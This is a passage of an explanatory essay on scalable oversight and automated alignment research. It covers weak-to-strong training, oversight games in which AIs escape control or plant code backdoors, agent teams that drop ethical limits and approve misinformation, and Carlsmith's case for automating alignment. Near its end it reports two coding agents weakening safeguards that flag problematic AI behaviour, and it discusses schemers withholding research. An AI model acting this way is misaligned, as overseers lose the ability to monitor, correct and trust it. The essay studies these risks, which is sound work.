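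Newer methods have raised the scores a lot. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents look for better ways to train one small open model with an even smaller one. Two human researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences after a week of tuning earlier methods, and the agents reached 0.97 in five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but gave no significant improvement when the company tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.

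The low preference scores of 2023 were therefore not a fixed limit. But the agents could submit unlimited attempts and see how each scored against the correct answers. People overseeing an AI much stronger than themselves would not have those answers, so they would have to choose a method on easier problems and hope that it carried over. The result for Claude Sonnet 4 suggests that it might not.

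Asking less of the weak supervisor may also help. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) had weak models criticise a strong model's answers instead of labelling them right or wrong, and the strong model improved on both reasoning and alignment tests. A critic can point out one bad step without being able to judge the whole answer.

### How many steps a chain should have

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated the chance that a whole chain of overseers succeeds. They treat each round as a contest between an overseer, called the Guard, and a system trying to escape its control, called Houdini. Both have Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

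1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one contest in 11. The researchers had language models play both roles in four games. They then worked out how each model's rating in each role depended on its general ability, as measured by a public ranking of chatbots.

One model of a chain divides the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system into equal steps. A system that has passed one contest becomes the Guard in the next. Every Guard has to win, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. The model uses whichever number of steps, from one to 20, makes that product highest.

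A simplified example shows why more steps can help or hurt. Suppose the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and ratings in both roles rise by one point for each point of general ability. The chance that the whole chain succeeds then depends on how much easier it is to guard than to escape, which the first column gives as the Guard's lead over an equally capable Houdini:

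| Guard's lead at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

A Guard with no advantage over an equally capable system has at best an even chance against one slightly more capable than itself, so each extra step in the chain adds another chance to fail. Christiano's small capability gaps between each overseer and the system it oversees help only if oversight is easier than evasion when the two are nearly equal. Even then, a chain can have too many steps to be safe.

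These are the researchers' estimates for the four games at a gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing AIs is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden fault that an AI has put in a program | 10.0% |
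| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The chances of successful oversight generally fall as the final system gets stronger. More hopefully, overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did in every game except Backdoor Code. If that continued, more capable Guards would have a larger advantage over equally capable opponents, and extra steps in the chain would become more useful.

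The games leave out a lot. The models deceived because the researchers told them to, and many of the hidden faults would have been obvious to a person. In the wargame, another AI decided whether the escape had worked. The researchers also tested each step separately, so a fault that one overseer missed could not weaken the next overseer.

No Guard trained its opponent, either. In Christiano's loop, the overseer shapes the new AI throughout training, and if this goes well, the new AI does not aim to escape. The estimates are closer to the chance of catching a hostile AI at every stage than to the chance that alignment carries over at every stage. They could be much too low if training usually works, or too high if overseers inherit each other's faults.

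### Groups of well-behaved models

Amplification also needs a group to be as safe as its members, an assumption Yudkowsky disputed with his bureaucracy example. Shen, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) have since tested something similar in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave 12 tasks to single Claude agents and to teams made from the same model. In ten tasks, a consultancy had to propose a business plan, such as a way for a bank to earn more from loans. In the other two, programmers had to build a system that recommended news or one that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

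With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams served the business goals better than single agents did but followed ethical standards less closely. For the consultancy, those standards came from Anthropic's published rules for Claude. People who rated a sample of the business plans agreed, giving the teams' plans an average ethics score of 0.38 and the single agents' plans 0.72. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the difference.

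The records of the teams' work suggest two causes. Managers split the task into narrow jobs and often left out the ethical limits, so an agent working on financial projections did not think about them. When an agent did raise a concern by email, others ignored it and stopped including that agent in their messages. In one run of the news task, an agent that had written a fairly balanced ranking system then approved a colleague's plan to promote as much misinformation as possible. Adding reviewers alone did not close the gap.

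This is a concern for Christiano's proposal, because its tree divides tasks in much the same way. But the fault seems at least partly fixable. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the difference in ethics scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.48 to 0.05 for the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 for the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.14 for the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with OpenAI's models, partly because GPT-4.1 scored poorly even when working alone.

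Groups can also change their members' opinions. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), 50 copies of a model took turns seeing everyone's opinions and stating their own. If the group started evenly divided, it tended towards one view, but if enough members started with the opposite view, the whole group could settle on that instead. This happened with one model and not with another on the same question. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that the number of members also matters, in ways that differ between models. Tests on a small group may therefore be a poor guide to how a large one behaves.

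None of this proves that a group of fully aligned agents would go wrong. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews several such experiments and notes that none establishes that its agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. But developers won't have perfectly aligned agents either, so the results are directly relevant to any chain they could build today.

### Conditions under which safety carries over

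*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a short proof that two safe agents can be unsafe together. Suppose one agent can read customers' bank details but cannot send anything outside the company, and another can send emails but cannot read the details. Neither can leak the details alone, but together they can. Spera proposes listing every minimal combination of abilities that leads to a forbidden result. A group is safe if its combined abilities include none of these. Checking a group against a finished list is quick, but making the list can be extremely hard for a large system.

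Spera, who has a provisional patent on the method, defines a safe agent as one that is unable to do harm. The proof therefore applies to agents that are safe because they are weak. Christiano's agents are supposed to be safe because they are trying to help. Two helpful agents could together have the means to cause a leak without wanting to, and they might still cause one by accident if neither knew what the other was doing.

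Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove the broader result that no test can determine for every agent whether it is safe. An agent might run a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, run a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe requires knowing whether the first program will finish, and no algorithm can work that out for every program. Limits on memory and running time make the question answerable in principle, but still impractical in general. The proof does not rule out designing a particular agent so that it is easy to check.

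Engineers already have a method for combining safe parts, called assume-guarantee reasoning. Each part is guaranteed to behave in a certain way as long as the others meet their own guarantees. Suppose two warehouse robots use a corridor that is too narrow for both. One is guaranteed to be in it only during even minutes, and the other only during odd minutes. If both guarantees hold, the robots never meet there, and neither needs any more information about the other.

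According to *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a contract can certify safety only if the separate promises together imply that the whole system is safe. *VACS* (2026) applies the idea to groups of language models, with a program that corrects each agent's unsafe actions. Its guarantee also requires messages to pass certain checks and agents to act in fixed rounds. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) notes that a proof covers only a model of the world. For example, an agent's records may show a payment within its budget even though the seller charged an extra fee.

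For a chain of AI overseers, the conditions come to roughly this:

- People can state exactly what it means for the whole system to be safe.
- The promises of the separate parts add up to that.
- Every part keeps its promise, even when it receives strange or hostile messages.
- The description of the system matches the world closely enough.
- Each new AI keeps the promises of the one it replaces, and the checks on this do not miss the same faults as the AI.

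No existing training process meets all of these. Training makes good behaviour more likely, as the improvement from Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5 suggests, but it can't guarantee that a model will keep a promise on every input. Nobody has an exact definition of safety for transformative work either.

Developers can get much closer for narrow rules if ordinary software enforces them from outside. A program that blocks any payment over $100 will do so for the tenth AI in a chain as reliably as for the first, because nobody has retrained the program. But such a program can only enforce rules that people know how to write down. It can stop an AI assistant from spending too much, but it can't check whether the assistant is giving the overseer honest advice about the next AI.

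## Handing alignment research to approved AI systems

Developers who can't tell whether an AI is giving honest advice about its successor could ask AI to help them find out. Many people who hope for a task that is both safe and sufficient choose alignment research. Approved systems would do the research needed to make the next systems safe, and people would judge it before relying on it. Even an AI no better than the best human researchers could make a difference, because it could do years of their work in weeks.

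### From a minimum viable product to Superalignment

In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed building a "minimum viable product" for alignment, borrowing the business term for the simplest version of a product worth having. He meant an AI that was aligned and capable enough to speed up the work of aligning stronger ones. He didn't think it would need access to the open internet. He also didn't think it had to be smarter than the best human experts, since machines can work faster and try more things at once.

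Leike relied on the idea that judging a proposal is easier than inventing it. He asked what the best of 100 alignment ideas from a future language model would look like, or the best of a million. If people couldn't recognise a good proposal from an AI, he argued, they would have the same trouble with proposals from other people, so refusing AI's help would not solve the problem. The main drawback he saw was that alignment research involves much the same daily work as other AI research, so by the time an AI could do alignment research, companies would probably be using it to automate other AI research too.

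OpenAI made this its official plan in July 2023. It set up a team called Superalignment under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team had four years to solve the problem, and its first goal was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. Leike told 80,000 Hours that he thought the approach was pretty likely to work.

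In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike distinguished between running experiments and deciding which ones are worth running. He expected AI to become very good at designing and running experiments whatever his team did. The team's job was to automate the choice of research directions, from the broadest questions down to what to try after finishing a paper, because this would speed up alignment in particular.

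The team lasted less than a year. In that time it produced the weak-to-strong experiments, in which GPT-4 learned from a much weaker supervisor. Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike complained publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had lost out to new products. He then joined Anthropic, where he has continued working towards an automated alignment researcher. OpenAI's plan ended before anyone could see whether it worked, so its failure is mainly evidence that a company may not give such a plan the resources it needs.

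### Which research people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends the idea in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He uses "alignment MVP" for an AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. A safe superintelligence would meet this definition, so an alignment MVP can't be harder to build than a safe superintelligence. If people could build a safe superintelligence on their own, they could also build an alignment MVP first and have it help with the rest. The MVP might also help them build a safe superintelligence when they could not have done so alone.

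People could go on supervising such an AI, and its safety might still depend on them. Carlsmith therefore asks how well they could judge its work. He sorts research by how people evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They see whether a measurement improved. | Making a model cheat less often on its tasks |
| Normal science | They test predictions, repeat experiments and check the mathematics. | Finding out whether training a model on insecure code makes it misbehave elsewhere |
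| Conceptual research | They think about it and argue. | Explaining why an AI that nobody has yet run would be safe |

An idea can count as normal science however hard it was to think of. Carlsmith includes Einstein's relativity, a huge conceptual advance, because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

He is fairly optimistic about automating research that people can test. Biologists and physicists have a good record of agreeing on their findings, and alignment researchers have the added advantages that they can change any part of the model they study and repeat experiments at the speed of a computer. They also often need less computing power than people trying to make AI more capable. He worries much more about conceptual research, because philosophers and forecasters have a poor record of settling their disagreements.

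Suppose AI does all checkable research ten times faster but doesn't speed up the rest. If half of alignment research is checkable, 100 weeks of it would shrink to 50 + 5 = 55 weeks. If 90% of the research that makes AI more capable is checkable, 100 weeks of that would shrink to 10 + 9 = 19 weeks. Alignment research would therefore fall behind even though it had sped up.

### Using experiments to unlock the rest

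Carlsmith hopes to avoid this by using the research that people can check to improve how they judge everything else. The plan has three stages:

1. Developers automate experimental alignment research, correcting the AI when its results turn out to be wrong.
2. They have it run huge numbers of experiments on ways of evaluating AI's work.
3. They use the methods that did best to evaluate conceptual research, and so automate that too.

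For the second stage, developers need questions whose answers they know but the people or AIs in the test do not. They could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the AI to reach the same results. They could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps readers find the ones they missed. For forecasting, they could train an AI only on text from before a certain date and ask it about later events.

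They could also study how an AI's good behaviour carries over to harder work. For example, if they can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, they can train the AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success on level 2 would be some evidence that it would also do well on level 3.

Carlsmith doesn't assume these methods will be very powerful. He doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could judge new research in string theory, even if they divided up the paper and listened to AIs debate it. But his approach only requires recognising research as good as a top human's, which should be much easier than judging the work of a superintelligence.

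Evidence about where the work came from also helps reviewers judge it. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed alibi partly because few people could invent one so consistent, but the same alibi from a superintelligence would prove very little. Reviewers usually know that a human colleague is trying to do the research well, but they may not know this about an AI. Carlsmith would look for evidence that the AI is trying by studying its behaviour in many situations and examining its internal workings.

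The last stage is the hardest to trust. A reviewer who catches the mistakes that researchers planted may miss a kind they never thought to plant. In string theory, an expert can also say afterwards whether the test succeeded, but nobody has a correct answer to check against when the question is how to align a superintelligence. Carlsmith's best reply is that the last stage may not be urgent. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP mostly with experimental research like today's, and could then use it to help answer the conceptual questions.

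### The objection that people can't tell who is right

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the plan in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. They compare alignment research to alchemy and argue that people can't tell good alignment ideas from bad ones, so an AI that produced a million ideas would be little help.

Carlsmith quotes an earlier version of this objection, in which Yudkowsky used his own dispute with Christiano as evidence. They had argued for years, and Yudkowsky believed both were honest, yet their listeners still could not tell who was right. With AI, he said, the same people would have to judge arguments from "aliens who are possibly lying".

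This is a strong point, and the long disagreement over amplification supports it. It also shows what is wrong with Leike's picture of choosing the best of a million ideas. Suppose one idea in 1,000 would work, and reviewers accept 90% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones. From a million ideas they accept 900 good ones and 99,900 bad ones, so fewer than 1% of the ideas they accept would work. Asking the AI for more ideas doesn't improve that percentage, but better tests do. If experiments cut the acceptance rate for bad ideas to 0.1%, reviewers accept 900 good ideas and 999 bad ones, and nearly half would work. However, if the AI has learned to write what reviewers like, they will accept more of the bad ideas.

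Carlsmith can reply that Yudkowsky and Christiano were mostly arguing about things nobody could test at the time. When a claim can be tested, both sides can repeat the experiment and agree on what happened. He also points out that alignment research is a young field and its arguments may become easier to settle. If those arguments would continue even after vastly more research, that would be a reason to doubt that any amount of work at the level of top human experts is enough, whether people or AIs do it. MIRI can accept that conclusion, since it already wants governments to halt superintelligence development.

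Critics say that developers can't safely test whether an AI would take over the world if it had a real chance to, because the test could be fatal. Carlsmith answers that people often make confident predictions about things they haven't tested. He could know Bob well enough to be sure that Bob would not stab him, without first handing Bob a knife. But people have long experience of friends with knives and none of an AI that could defeat them, and such an AI might behave differently because it could. Carlsmith agrees that an AI able to deceive its testers is a crucial problem, and hopes that experiments on weaker systems will help to solve it.

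Another objection is that people must understand a superintelligence extremely well to make it safe, as engineers must understand a rocket. Carlsmith largely agrees, but says engineers got most of their understanding of rockets and nuclear reactors from experiments and mathematics rather than pure argument. He also expects the AIs doing the research to hold much of the necessary understanding, so humans may not need all of it. MIRI would object most to this, since people would then be trusting the AIs' understanding in place of their own.

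### How much research AI did in 2026

AI improved quickly at research during 2026. In February, *ResearchGym* (2026) described an agent that beat the starting solution in only one of 15 attempts at machine-learning research problems and completed about a quarter of the subtasks. It was often too confident in weak hypotheses. In one run, though, it beat the solution in a paper that a leading conference had highlighted.

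OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so these figures may overstate the agents' improvement. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

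The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers at the company still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind one recent model, GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for Astra's successor. One had no confidence that human researchers would keep their advantage in ideas. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, which covers earlier OpenAI figures, notes that high-level planning was only a small part of the agents' work. They mostly wrote code, ran evaluations and fixed technical problems. In Leike's terms, they ran experiments much more than they chose research directions.

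Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. An AI leads a task if it does most of the work from a broad request while a person supervises. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic got this figure. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, messages and documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how far AI had automated them. Claude worked with people or took the lead in more than 90% of the work Anthropic measured, but none of it was fully autonomous.

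Claude graded its own share of the work, so the figure would be too high if the model tends to overrate its contribution. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded to provide much evidence. The new method covers far more work, but people outside the company will need to check the grades. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators.

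METR's assessment at Anthropic found that the company's models were improving at nearly twice the earlier rate, but it covers only clearly defined tasks. The Rundown AI reports a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8 times and says Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from the published version. Globaia's summary says METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, with substantial uncertainty. METR did not think AI could yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

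None of these figures measures alignment research separately. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's count of contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area OpenAI tracked. OpenAI attributed the rise to new staff, people moving into safety work and the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. The count shows where researchers put their effort, but it doesn't measure how much of the work AI did or how good the work was.

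### Alignment research accepted on a score

The clearest case from 2026 of AI systems doing alignment research is the nine Claude agents that searched for better weak-to-strong training methods. Human researchers first chose the problem and the measure of success, then the agents proposed methods and tried them. A method counted as better if its score went up, whether or not people understood why it worked or agreed that it was a good idea. In Carlsmith's terms, the researchers had turned a piece of alignment research into a "number go up" task.

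The agents automated a large part of a research project. But their best method did not significantly improve Claude Sonnet 4, so the score poorly predicted what would work on a model that people use. The failed trial was useful because Anthropic learned not to rely on the method.

A contest to train a small language model as fast as possible has raised similar problems. METR (2026) lists several reasons why faster times are hard to interpret:

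- An agent may have seen the winning idea in its training data.
- The record shows the ideas that worked but leaves out those that failed.
- A trick that helps a small model may not help a large one.

Even so, some ideas from the contest have carried over. Developers have used one, a training method called Muon, in very large models such as Kimi K2. The score is also precise enough that METR could estimate in July that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

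Alignment researchers can use contests like this too, but the final check is more dangerous for them. If a company tries a new training method on a large model and it doesn't help, the company has wasted some money. But if the method was supposed to stop a very capable AI from deceiving people, the company may not learn that it failed until the AI has deceived someone.

### Alignment research approved on inspection

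People can also check an AI's work by reading it. This works well where they agree about what counts as a mistake. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, with machine-checkable versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, The Rundown AI reports. It also revised 14 others that day. An argument that an AI is safe could contain an equally small mistake, but few of its steps would be as easy to check.

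Inspection also takes people's time. Anthropic gives an example in which Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it, as an approval-bounded agent would. But Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and people could have inspected only a tiny fraction of them.

Other software does most of the checking. IT之家 explains that one system examines what an agent is about to do and can block it, which it did about once in every 47,000 decisions, or more than 20,000 times in the month. Another system examines what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 conversation records a week, of which the 50 or so most urgent go to a person. People therefore rely on software to detect what they would object to, and they review too few records themselves to learn much about what it misses.

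Checking an agent's work may be enough to catch ordinary mistakes, but it is much less reassuring if the agent is trying to get around the checks. Carlsmith compares this to reviewing an employee's work. A manager who expects honest errors can check much less carefully than one who suspects the employee wants the company to fail. An AI secretly working against people could also hold back good ideas, and no amount of checking would reveal research it had chosen not to do.

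Carlsmith thought in 2025 that current models were very unlikely to be scheming in this way, and that the first AIs able to do top-level alignment research might not be either. He suggests giving them short tasks and training them with methods such as MONA, so that they have less reason to develop long-term aims. Soares thinks valuable research requires an AI to keep re-examining its purpose, and he expects AIs to become dangerous before they are much use. Some people go further and argue that any AI doing serious science would scheme. If serious science includes mathematics, the machine-checked proofs of 2026 are evidence against that claim, unless the models that wrote them were scheming undetected.

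If the available AIs turned out to be schemers, Carlsmith would first look for another plan. If he found none, he would use them only for research that people could check very thoroughly, prevent them from escaping or manipulating anyone, and stop relying on them as soon as their work made it possible to build something more trustworthy. He finds this fallback frightening, and it would rule out most conceptual research, where a schemer could do the most damage with a persuasive but false argument.

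In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. An agent that does alignment research will often need to work on such safeguards. Whether or not today's agents are schemers, developers will have to let it study and change copies of these safeguards without giving it access to the ones that monitor it.
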